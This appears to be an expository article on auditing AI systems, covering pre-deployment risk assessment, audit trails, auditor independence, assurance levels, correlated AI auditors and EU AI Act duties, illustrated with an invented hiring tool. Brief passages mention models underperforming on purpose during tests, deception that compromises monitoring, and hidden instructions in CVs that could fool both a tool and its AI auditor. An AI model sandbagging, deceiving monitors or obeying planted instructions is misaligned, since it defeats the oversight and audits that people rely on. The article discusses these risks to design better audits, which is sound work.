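# Auditing AI Systems: Risk Assessment Before Deployment, Audit Trails and Legal Compliance

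## What an AI audit checks and where its three parts come from

An AI audit checks an AI system, and the organisation responsible for it, against stated requirements. An auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the requirements and reports a conclusion that others can rely on, including customers, regulators, insurers and the people the system makes decisions about. Much of the vocabulary comes from accounting, where outside auditors check companies' financial statements for investors and lenders. AI systems now help decide who gets a job interview or a loan, but people outside the company that built a system can seldom see how it works, so lawmakers and researchers have looked to auditing as a way to check these systems.

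An AI audit can cover a system's risk assessment, its audit trail and its legal compliance. The ex ante risk assessment is a documented study, made before deployment, of what harm the system could do, how likely and severe that harm is, and what the organisation will do about it. The audit trail is a preserved record of the system's operation that lets others work out later what it did. The compliance check tests whether the system and its operator meet the legal duties that apply to them. Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021) combined the three in a single scheme in *Governing AI safety through independent audits*, and legislators have since made parts of it compulsory.

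### Audits, tests, certificates and investigations

The most widely applicable definition of an audit comes from ISO, the international standards body. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for finding out how far an organisation, called the auditee, fulfils a set of audit criteria. These criteria are requirements that can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. The auditor compares verifiable and relevant evidence with the criteria. Each comparison produces a finding, and the auditor weighs all the findings to reach a conclusion.

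A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or its operator, and "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true. An audit can draw on both. An evaluation might find that a medical model names the right disease in 91 per cent of test cases, but an auditor cannot judge whether that is good enough until somebody has stated what score the model must reach and on which patients. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a company by tests of its model alone, because risk also arises from the surrounding software, the hardware and the way the company makes decisions.

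Audits and risk assessments are easily confused because an audit often examines a risk assessment. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by their output. A risk assessment is open-ended and may produce a ranked list of concerns, whereas an audit must reach a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that readers can act on it. In the paper's procedure, certification is a separate step after the audit. ISO describes a certificate as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. A certificate therefore gives the result, while the audit report should also give the evidence and reasoning.

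A regulator's investigation differs from an audit in what triggers it and what it can lead to. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed audit systems in finance, health, transport and other fields, found that public inspections more often follow a complaint or a sign of higher risk than a fixed schedule, because regulators have limited staff. An investigation can end in a fine or an order, which an auditor has no power to impose. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (European Commission, 2024), which sets the rules for yearly audits of very large online platforms and search engines, describes those audits as one of several sources of information for regulators. A negative audit is therefore not an official ruling that a company broke the law, and a regulator can still open a case after a positive one.

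Writers disagree about whether work done without the company's cooperation counts as an audit. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) apply the term to an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found racial bias in COMPAS, a system that American courts used to predict reoffending. Raji and colleagues rate such outside work very highly but note that by convention it is not an audit, and Lam and colleagues follow them. The narrower usage seems more helpful, because an auditor answers to criteria fixed in advance and needs formal access to the system, whereas a journalist picks the question and works with whatever data is available.

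### Who conducts the audit

Audits are conventionally classed as internal, second-party or third-party. In an internal audit, an organisation examines itself or hires someone to do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer or another party with an interest in the organisation examines it, as when a city government tests a facial recognition product for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, a body independent of both parties does the examining, such as a certification firm or a public authority. Raji and colleagues give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration examining a medical AI tool before it reaches the market.

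These labels do not settle how to classify an audit by a consultant whom the auditee chooses and pays. Raji and colleagues point out that some people call this a third-party audit, while others refuse to call it external at all. The stricter term "independent audit" means an audit by an outside party with no stake in the result. Lam and colleagues accept that an auditor paid by the auditee can qualify if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest, as is normal in financial auditing. Whether such safeguards work depends on how organisations choose auditors and what access they grant them.

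### What an auditor can conclude

An audit opinion is the auditor's formal conclusion on whether a company met a requirement. Under the EU's platform rules, an opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Both kinds of positive opinion mean that the company complied. The comments are either remarks on the benchmarks the company used to measure itself or recommended improvements that do not change the conclusion. A negative opinion means that the company did not comply. Every opinion must rest on "reasonable assurance", which the European Commission defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each obligation and then combines these into an overall opinion, which is negative if any one of them is negative.

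When the evidence is too thin for any of these, the EU rules require the auditor to explain why but don't name the outcome. Financial auditors call it a disclaimer of opinion, and their scale is generally finer. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish version of an international standard, the opinion depends on whether the auditor found an error or merely lacked evidence, and on whether the effects are "pervasive", which roughly means that they spread through the accounts or distort a large part of them.

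| What the auditor found | Financial audit | EU platform audit |
|---|---|---|
| A material error with limited effects, or a breach of one obligation | Qualified opinion | Negative |
| Material errors with pervasive effects, or breaches of many obligations | Adverse opinion | Negative |
| Too little evidence, with possible effects that are material but limited | Qualified opinion | No conclusion on the obligation, with reasons |
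| Too little evidence, with possible effects that are material and pervasive | Disclaimer of opinion | No conclusion, with reasons |

"Positive with comments" is much milder than a qualified opinion, which means that the accounts are sound except for a material problem or a possible one. The comments may not concern compliance itself. The EU scale has no overall grade for "sound except in one respect", so a platform that breaches one duty gets the same negative opinion as one that breaches twenty, and readers must go through the individual conclusions to tell them apart.

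The financial standard also covers what an auditor must do when the audited organization withholds evidence. The auditor must ask management to lift the restriction and, if management refuses, look for another way to get the evidence. If that fails and the possible effects are both material and pervasive, the auditor must resign where possible and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Under a similar rule, an AI company that withheld its records from the auditor could not receive a clean result by default.

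### The 2021 proposal

In 2021, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX and a series involving Tesla's automated driving, Falco and colleagues proposed the "Independent Audit of AI Systems". It has three principles, which they called AAA: assessments, audit trails and adherence. The group of twenty came from universities, NASA, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Singapore's media and data regulator, among other places, and included a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board. They argued that the field had plenty of principles but little enforcement. They cited a survey of 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, of which 73 mentioned transparency and 68 mentioned justice and fairness. They proposed the audit in place of such lists, which they argued give little practical help to people who design or run a system.

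*Assessments* come before a system goes into use. Developers and operators list the risks to public safety and find acceptable ways to reduce them. They consider everyone the system might affect, since a company can overlook harms outside its own experience. Existing safety standards rank risks by probability and severity, which helps determine protective measures, including how closely people should supervise the system. For systems that keep learning, the assessment also lists assumptions to recheck as they go out of date. The authors wanted minimum specifications for automated systems like those that building codes set for architects, but they admitted that nobody had yet written them. Without them, an auditor can see that a developer has considered a risk but has no agreed minimum for judging the remedy.

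*Audit trails* are modelled on the flight data recorder, the "black box" that stores an aircraft's actions and the conditions it flew in. Investigators use it after accidents and near misses, and the authors credited it with much of aviation's safety record. What to store would vary by industry. A medical device might log sensor readings and the time of every keypress, while trading firms, which already record each trade, might need to add how a machine contributed to the decision. The authors also acknowledged a limit to the comparison. Flight recorders are useful because trained investigators at trusted agencies combine the data with witness testimony and physical evidence. Social robotics, one of their examples, had neither a standard recorder nor a settled procedure for investigating accidents.

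*Adherence* means meeting the rules of each place and sector in which a system operates. For example, a robot in an assisted-living home may be subject to both a city's privacy rules and healthcare regulation. Falco and colleagues suggested a national oversight board for each industry, with regional committees where needed, to settle doubtful cases that audits reveal. They conceded that this would create more regulatory bodies, but judged that the benefits of having many small, agile regulators would outweigh this drawback.

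The scheme as a whole is modelled on financial audit. According to the proposal, the US securities regulator made generally accepted accounting principles compulsory for listed companies less than 18 months after their introduction in 1973, and people have since trusted audited accounts except in cases of fraud such as Enron. AI would get a similar set of rules through an open, consensus-based process that turns laws, guidelines and good practice into "binary (compliant/non-compliant) audit rules". The auditor would see confidential material and publish a verdict, so companies could keep their trade secrets.

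Binary rules are attractive because two auditors with the same evidence should reach the same answer. An auditor can say yes or no to whether a company completed a risk assessment before launch, but needs judgement to decide whether it identified the right risks, as the EU's platform rules require. Financial auditors also have more than two answers available, including the qualified opinion. It is also unclear whether legal duties can be made binary. Accountants had their principles before the regulator imposed them, whereas Lam and colleagues, writing three years after the proposal, still described AI auditing as an industry without agreed standards.

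Under the proposal, insurers, courts and government agencies could make audits happen. Insurers need to know who caused an accident, and automation makes this harder to work out. For example, a garage might disturb a self-driving car's sensors while repairing a flat tyre, and the car might later crash. An insurer could refuse cover to any operator without a risk assessment and continuous logs. Courts could decide in negligence cases what precautions a careful company would have taken. Agencies could fine companies or shut them down, though the authors preferred incentives such as tax relief while regulators were still learning about the risks.

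Agencies and legislatures have begun to require audits. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the EU requires yearly audits of the largest platforms. It looks less certain that insurers will do the same. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harm from their policies, partly because they lack the data to price it. Audits might supply that data, but insurers that don't cover AI-related harm have no way to demand them.

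### Why each part needs the others

A hypothetical tool ranks 200,000 job applications a year for employers in New York City and the EU. Before release, its provider writes in a risk assessment that the tool might rank older applicants too low because it learned from past hires, most of whom were young. The provider adjusts the tool and rates the remaining risk as small, a prediction that can be checked only against a record of the rankings. In this example, 40,000 of the applicants are over fifty. A proportional share of the top tenth would be 4,000 of them, but the log shows 2,400. The gap would not prove unfairness, since older people may have applied for different jobs, but an auditor would have reason to investigate how the tool ranks them.

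Without the assessment, the log might not have revealed the gap. Engineers decide what to store by thinking about what could go wrong, and if nobody had thought about age, the log might have held no data from which to infer it. Falco and colleagues likewise expected designers to choose what a recorder stores based on the risk of failure and the severity of the harm.

The law requires some checks however small the provider believes the risks to be. New York City's hiring law, as Lam and colleagues describe it, requires a comparison of results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age. The provider raised the question of the missing 1,600 applicants through its own assessment. A compliance check against that law alone would not have covered them, even though other laws forbid age discrimination.

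### The limits of the proposal

Falco and colleagues wrote about consequential, life-critical systems that large organisations use in fields such as healthcare, transport and financial trading. They defined safety broadly to include emotional and financial harm, but set aside effects on social justice and the environment, though they thought the principles might also apply there. A hiring tool is at the edge of that scope or outside it. Its typical harm is discrimination, which rarely shows up in a single event like a crash and may be visible only across thousands of decisions. The flight recorder is an imperfect guide to such cases because investigators would need to compare many ordinary decisions rather than reconstruct one failure.

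The authors also had not tried the scheme on a working system, and they wrote that it "will require testing and refinement" on systems in active use. Later audits have tested parts of it. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out audits under the New York City law, added a risk assessment and a check of internal governance to the statistical comparison that the law requires, on the grounds that the numbers are hard to trust without them. Their audits therefore combine two of the three principles, but none of their main criteria requires a running record of what the tool did.

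## Choosing the auditor, the scope and the access

Much of what an audit can find depends on decisions the auditor and auditee make before anyone looks at evidence. They agree which system the auditor will examine, how sure the auditor must be, what the auditor may see and who pays. If the agreed scope is too narrow, the audit can miss the system's worst problem and still produce a favourable report.

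### Drawing the boundary

The hypothetical tool that ranks 200,000 job applications a year shows how much such an agreement must specify. The provider is the company that developed the tool and supplies it under its own name. It licenses a language model from another firm and has trained the model further on records of past hires. One program converts each CV to text, the model scores the text against the job description, and a filter removes applicants who lack a required licence. The deployers are the employers in New York City and the EU that use the tool. Their recruiters usually read only the top tenth of each list.

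The agreement should name the version of the tool being audited, for example release 3.2 with the model and filter settings in force on 1 March. It should also state the tool's purpose, here choosing whom to interview, and where it will be used, which determines what law applies. An employer that used the same tool to pick staff for redundancy could not rely on the audit, because the auditor would have tested the tool for a different decision.

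An audit of the language model alone would miss several ways this tool could fail. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 publications on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. They found that these audits cover the connections between a system's components, between the system and its surroundings, and between different AI systems. In the invented tool, the conversion program might drop employment dates before the model reads them, recruiters might treat the ranking as a final decision, or the model's supplier might release an update that changes the scores.

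An auditor who examines only part of a company or system may draw a wrong conclusion about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". A company may run many versions of a model, and the auditor may see only the best behaved. A looser filter or a new data source introduced after the audit may also alter the results, even if the model stays the same. Such errors are the main reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the most advanced developers as whole companies.

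A wider scope costs more, but some parts add more to the cost than others. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of audit, based on judgement rather than measurement. It rates audits of models as giving the most direct evidence of dangerous behaviour, but also as the most expensive and the fastest to go out of date, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. It rates audits of governance, such as who may approve or stop a release, as the cheapest and longest lasting, with audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, in between.

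Because systems change, Brundage and colleagues recommend that each conclusion state the conditions it depends on and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For the invented tool, a new model from the supplier would be such a change. They also want auditors to record their questions and measures of success before seeing results, but to keep the right to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. Without that right, an auditor who noticed a problem in the filter while auditing the model could not investigate it.

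### How sure the auditor must be

Auditors in other fields give either limited or reasonable assurance. The EU requires reasonable assurance in its platform audits. Limited assurance takes less work and supports a weaker statement, usually that the auditor found no sign of a serious problem. Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best available.

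| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
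| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus unannounced inspections and hardware checks by several separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week test found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers receive. That auditor could report that the company followed its approval procedure for a particular release.

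The two upper levels are meant to deal with companies that might lie. An AAL-3 auditor watches major decisions as the company makes them, and the auditee may not be the one who pays. AAL-4 borrows from arms control verification, and the authors suggest governments might need it to check an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

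The recommended minimum, AAL-1, is weak. Brundage and colleagues concede that work at this level would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields, and a customer who reads that a company "passed an audit" may well assume a more thorough review. The audit report therefore needs to state the level next to the conclusion.

The same choice arises for the invented hiring tool, although the levels were designed for much larger developers. After a few weeks of test applications, the auditor might be able to state that it found no sign of age bias in those tests. To state that the provider checks every release for age bias, the auditor would need months of records. A yearly AAL-1 audit would cost between $1.50 and $3 per application under Brundage and colleagues' estimates, which they call very uncertain. An audit of a single hiring tool should be cheaper, but the expense would still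 be a burden for small providers. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might not launch a product if they had to pay for even the lowest level.

### What each form of access can answer

An auditor with query access, often called black-box access, can test a system's behaviour by sending it inputs and seeing the outputs. For the invented tool, the auditor could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the year of graduation and count how often the older applicant ranks lower. The results would not show why the rankings differ or whether employers use the version tested.

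Partial ("grey-box") or complete ("white-box") access to a model's internals lets an auditor look for the causes of its behaviour and for hidden abilities. An auditor might switch off the model's safeguards to see what it does without them, train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, or look for signs that it performs badly on purpose during tests. In the hiring example, the auditor could check whether the model infers age from dates on a CV when the application form never asks for age. The auditor could also see from the training data how few past hires were over fifty. Neither the model's internals nor its training data would show what recruiters do with the ranking.

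To examine people's conduct, the auditor needs access to documents and staff. Gomez and colleagues divide a company's information into structural material such as safety policies and organisation charts, procedural material such as internal reports, operational material such as incident records and interviews, and technical material such as code and logs. Suppose the invented provider's policy requires a manager to approve each release after a check for age bias. The policy shows only that the rule exists. The release records should show the manager's signature, but an engineer might tell the auditor that the manager signs without reading the results of the check. The auditor also has to ask whether anyone could have changed the records afterwards.

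Companies worry that deep access will expose trade secrets or let someone steal a model. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a small team examines confidential material in an isolated "clean room" and takes no part in related business decisions. Auditors can also work on a company's premises or on monitored devices. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have tried software that protects both the auditor's tests and the company's model, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

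Confidentiality agreements can also hide what an auditor was unable to report. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) accept that auditors may have to sign them but argue that the agreements should be public. Readers could then see which subjects the auditor had promised not to discuss. Auditors have trouble insisting on publication when they negotiate alone with a company that can hire someone else.

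Sometimes the auditee cannot grant the access an auditor needs. The invented provider licenses its model, so it may have no right to show an auditor the model's internals or training data. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company could appeal only through an online form. If the invented provider has as little influence over its supplier, it would struggle to demand an audit. Its auditor can still test the finished tool, but should state which questions about the model remain open.

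If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference and assume the missing evidence would have been unfavourable. They cite financial auditing standards as a precedent, but under the international standard, missing evidence leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, which is milder than a finding against the company. A disclaimer seems safer when the auditor cannot tell whether the company is hiding a fault or protecting a secret.

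### Who appoints and pays the auditor

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes in high-risk industries, including aviation safety and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, and considers how the choice of auditor affects the auditor's incentives. Government bodies answer to the public and can have legal powers and security clearances, but they are slow to add staff. Auditors appointed by a public authority have a reason to work carefully if they want to be appointed again. Auditors chosen by the company they audit have a reason to be lenient, because they also want to be rehired, although private firms can expand faster than government bodies. Internal auditors know the product and have the best access, but they work for the company.

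For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to model internals. Under public oversight, private firms could handle governance and security audits and tests that only require querying the model. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this work. They compared auditing regimes and found that public bodies tend to be more involved where risks are severe and information is sensitive, but they did not measure whether those regimes catch more faults.

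AI companies and philanthropists currently provide most of the money for outside assessments of frontier systems. A fee that does not depend on the result is the minimum safeguard, but Brundage and colleagues do not think it is enough, because an auditor may still fear losing future work or access to the next model. A company can also change auditors from one year to the next, as X has done under the EU's platform rules.

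Rules from finance and other fields could reduce this pressure. They include a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and its client, a ban on selling consulting services to the same client, and a limit on the share of an audit firm's yearly fees that may come from one company, typically 10 or 15 per cent. A firm needs at least ten clients to stay within 10 per cent. There are few frontier developers, so a firm that audited only them could hardly comply, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher. The invented tool's auditor would have less trouble because many companies sell hiring software.

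Other payment models would remove the direct link between auditor and auditee. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. The money could also come from business customers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry-wide levy. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these models work and did not recommend one, though they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Each model has drawbacks. For example, insurers that exclude AI-related harm have no reason to pay, and an industry body that collected the levy might favour its members when choosing auditors.

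### Finding competent auditors

An auditor of a frontier developer needs to understand AI testing, safety, security and corporate governance, and sometimes a specialist subject such as biological weapons. An audit of the hypothetical hiring tool would instead need a statistician, a software engineer, and people who know employment law and recruitment. Few firms have all the necessary skills, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole result.

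Specialists in frontier AI are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of these systems. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had between 21 and 50 staff. Demand will grow, partly because Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

Strict independence rules make the shortage worse because many of the people who understand these systems hold shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit but let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings. Former employees could do narrow technical tasks before their waiting period ends. This compromise is reasonable as long as the lead auditor can check the specialists' work. If nobody else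 on the team understands that work, the audit's conclusion depends on the person with the conflict of interest.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. These requirements add to the general rules for certifiers of management systems. IEC (2025), the co-publisher, says they are meant to help certifiers demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability. BSI says in the British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), that there are specific criteria for certifiers' staff because the market is new. In *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), the Estonian standards body EVS lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the subjects that make AI different.

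This kind of certificate covers how a company manages its AI work. The invented provider could hold one even if release 3.2 ranked older applicants too low, because the certifier would have examined the company's procedures and not necessarily that release. An employer that wants the tool itself assessed needs a separate audit.

Manheim and colleagues think that writing more standards could do harm, because competing documents soon go out of date. In less than a year, for example, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to handle images, so a safety standard written for the original would no longer have been adequate. Fixed tests also become less reliable once their questions are public, because developers may train a model on them, deliberately or not. Manheim and colleagues therefore propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would update audit methods and answer questions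 about new cases, much as the US accounting standards board does. It would rely mainly on principles, with some minimum rules.

Brundage and colleagues want a body with more power, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed US companies. It would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. A second auditor could test an audit's quality by repeating it with the same access. Both groups recognise that industry could gain too much influence over such a body, and Brundage and colleagues would reserve many of its seats for people from outside the AI and audit industries. Frequent updates to the criteria also create a problem for auditees, which need to know the requirements before the audit begins. The board would have to keep the criteria unchanged during each audit, even while revising them for the next.

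### When the auditor uses AI

Auditors have begun to use AI systems to test controls across whole sets of records instead of samples. This could ease the shortage of experts, but the auditor's AI may have the same weaknesses as the system it checks. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that independence should cover shared technology as well as people and money. If the invented tool and its auditor use models from the same family, a hidden instruction in a CV that works on one is likely to work on the other. Models that judge text also tend to give higher ratings to text that resembles their own output.

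Suppose the provider's checks miss a certain type of fault 10 per cent of the time, and so does the auditor's AI. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss it 1 per cent of the time. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss it 5.5 per cent of the time. The auditor's AI then catches only 45 per cent of the faults that got past the provider, instead of 90 per cent.

Adding more AI auditors of the same kind helps surprisingly little. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate the number of independent auditors to which a group is equivalent with a formula from survey sampling:

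effective auditors = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of auditors and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two auditors' misses. When ρ is 0, one auditor's misses don't help predict another's, and when it is 1, all the auditors miss the same faults. The formula comes from the variance of the group's average miss rate. If each auditor misses a fault with probability *p*, that variance is p(1 − p)/n multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For *m* independent auditors, it would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the number of effective auditors.

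At a correlation of 0.5, two auditors count as 1.33, nine as 1.8 and ninety-nine as 1.98. The formula approaches 1/ρ as *n* grows, so the number never exceeds two.

The 0.5 is an assumption, and nobody has measured the figure for AI auditors. The closest evidence Ghanem and Al-Bander cite is a test in which nine language models from seven families graded text. Together the models were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. The figure may not carry over from grading to auditing, but it suggests that a model from another supplier will still share some of the same blind spots. In an older experiment, Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that people had written independently, and found that the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict.

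Ghanem and Al-Bander also modelled the choice between hiring an outside auditor and using different technology. In their model, an external firm that used the auditee's model family caught and reported 8.9 per cent of the faults the auditee had missed, for the type of fault it handled worst. An internal team with several suppliers' models and a rule-based checking program reached 51.6 per cent, or 30.6 per cent on more cautious assumptions. These percentages illustrate how an outside auditor can lose much of its value by relying on the auditee's technology, but they are not predictions for real audits, because Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs themselves.

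A different kind of check is likely to help more than another copy of the same model. A person can repeat the most important checks, or a simple program can count how many applicants from each age group reach the top tenth. Such a program can't be fooled the way a language model can, but it finds only what it was written to find. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, neither ISO/IEC 42006 nor New York City's definition of an independent auditor covers shared technology. An audit agreement can cover it by requiring both sides to disclose which models they use. If either refuses, Ghanem and Al-Bander would not treat the two systems as independent.

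### How published audits compare

Davis and colleagues compared AI audits with aviation, where certification requires independent outside auditors, a traceable process based on a recognised standard, and tests of the whole system. They screened 4,259 documents and selected 58 that covered more than the model itself. Most of these still lacked an independent outside auditor, and nearly 75 per cent took an internal approach. More than half did not define the auditor's role. Fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the 58 publications set out to assess 33 different qualities, from accuracy to trust.

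These figures describe research more than commercial practice. About two-thirds of the publications proposed a method rather than applying an existing one. The database searches, which ended in November 2024, favoured academic work and would have missed paid audits whose reports stayed private. Even so, Davis and colleagues concluded that what researchers call a system audit often resembles ordinary evaluation. They suspect access is part of the reason, because a company's own developers and managers already have the data and models that an outsider would have to negotiate for.

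## Assessing risk before a system is deployed

EU law will require a risk assessment before hiring tools and other high-risk systems are deployed, but it leaves the provider to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### From intended use to a decision

The assessment starts with the system's intended purpose. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from two of Europe's standards bodies, follows the EU AI Act in defining this as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. If the website for the hypothetical hiring tool advertised it for finding a company's weakest staff as well as for choosing whom to interview, the assessment would have to cover both uses.

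The provider then lists the misuse it can reasonably foresee, whether deliberate or accidental. An employer might use the rankings to decide whom to make redundant, or a hurried recruiter might reject every applicant outside the top tenth without reading their applications, even if the instructions require reading some of them.

The next step is to list the people affected. For the hiring tool, the list should include parents returning to work, people who have been ill, people who trained abroad and, if employers use the tool for apprenticeships, applicants under 18. In 2021, Falco and colleagues considered feedback from such people a necessary part of an assessment, but acknowledged that collecting it was not existing practice.

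The draft standard divides the next step, identifying hazards, into a chain from hazard to risk scenario to hazardous situation to harm. For the hiring tool, the hazard might be that few past hires in the training data had career gaps. The model may then give a qualified applicant with a gap a low score, the recruiter may never open the application, and the applicant loses an interview. The provider can break this chain by changing the data or the model, or by getting recruiters to read more applications. Published lists can suggest hazards to consider. Falco and colleagues mention a British robotics standard with 20 ethical hazards, each with advice on reducing it.

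The provider also estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. Suppose 10,000 of the tool's 200,000 applicants a year are qualified people with a career gap of more than a year. In tests on old applications, 20 per cent of qualified people without a gap reach the top tenth, but only 12 per cent of those with one. The difference of 8 percentage points would keep about 800 of these people a year out of the top tenth. One missed interview is a moderate harm, but someone who applies to ten employers that use the same tool may miss all ten.

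Different components need different tests. For features that engineers understand well, Falco and colleagues recommend formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program has a certain property. The provider might prove that its licence filter never rejects a licence on the approved list. For the language model's judgement of a CV, which can't be verified this way, Falco and colleagues would use methods such as stress tests.

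The provider then chooses protective measures, judges the risk that remains and decides whether to release the tool. It should consider the risks together as well as separately, because a nurse who trained abroad and took three years off could be harmed by two faults that each looked minor. The provider could release the tool fully, limit it to certain jobs, run a pilot or not release it at all. The assessment should name the person who made the decision and list the events that would require a new assessment, such as a new model from the supplier, use in another country, a run of similar complaints or a harm greater than forecast.

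### Two entries in a risk register

A risk register lists each risk with its measure and the person responsible. These two entries for the invented tool also include the log event that would show the forecast was wrong.

| Risk | Estimate before the measure | Measure | Residual risk | Owner | Log event that would reveal the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model ranks qualified people with career gaps too low | 800 people a year miss the top tenth | Replace employment dates with total years of experience before scoring | 200 people a year; accepted because the difference in tests fell to 2 points and the limit was 3 | Provider's head of machine learning | A recruiter marks a low-ranked applicant with a gap as qualified during a random check |
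| The filter removes people whose valid licence comes from another country | 300 of 1,000 such people a year | Send unrecognised licences to a recruiter instead of rejecting them | 15 people a year, if recruiters wrongly reject 5 per cent; accepted with a review every quarter | Recruitment manager at each employer | A second check finds that a licence the recruiter rejected was valid |

The first entry works only if somebody reads applications that the tool ranked low. Recruiters normally stop at the top tenth, so the provider would have to ask employers to check a random sample of the rest. One per cent of the remaining 180,000 applications would be 1,800 a year. The log must also keep the length of each career gap, even though it is no longer an input to the model. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the measure had worked.

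Some checks need more sensitive data. Many career gaps result from illness, and a provider checking whether disabled applicants rank too low might need health data, which EU law restricts. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to detect bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, extends this permission to deployers where the data is strictly necessary, with the same safeguards.

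### What Articles 9 and 27 require

Article 9 of the AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, which include software that sorts CVs for recruitment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. For the invented tool, the duty starts in December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to run a documented risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate those that could arise from normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also use data collected after release to look for risks it missed.

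The provider first removes or reduces a risk through design as far as is technically feasible, then adds controls for whatever it cannot eliminate, and also gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If hiding employment dates from the model would reduce the risk, the hiring tool's provider would therefore have to do so, and could not rely on a warning in the manual instead. The provider must also test the system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance. For the hiring tool, it must set the register's limit of 3 points before it sees the result of 2 points.

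Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. For example, the provider of a hiring system can only partly reduce the risk that an employer will ignore the instructions and reject every low-ranked applicant. The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 covers how a particular organisation uses a system, but few private employers have to carry one out.

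According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the duty falls on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. A city government that used the invented tool to recruit staff would have to carry out the assessment, but a private retailer using the same tool on far more applicants would not. The retailer might still need a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

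Before first using the system, the deployer must describe how it will use it, how often and for how long. It must also identify who is likely to be affected and what specific harms they face, and explain how people will oversee the system. The description must include what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, of the results. It must update the information if circumstances change.

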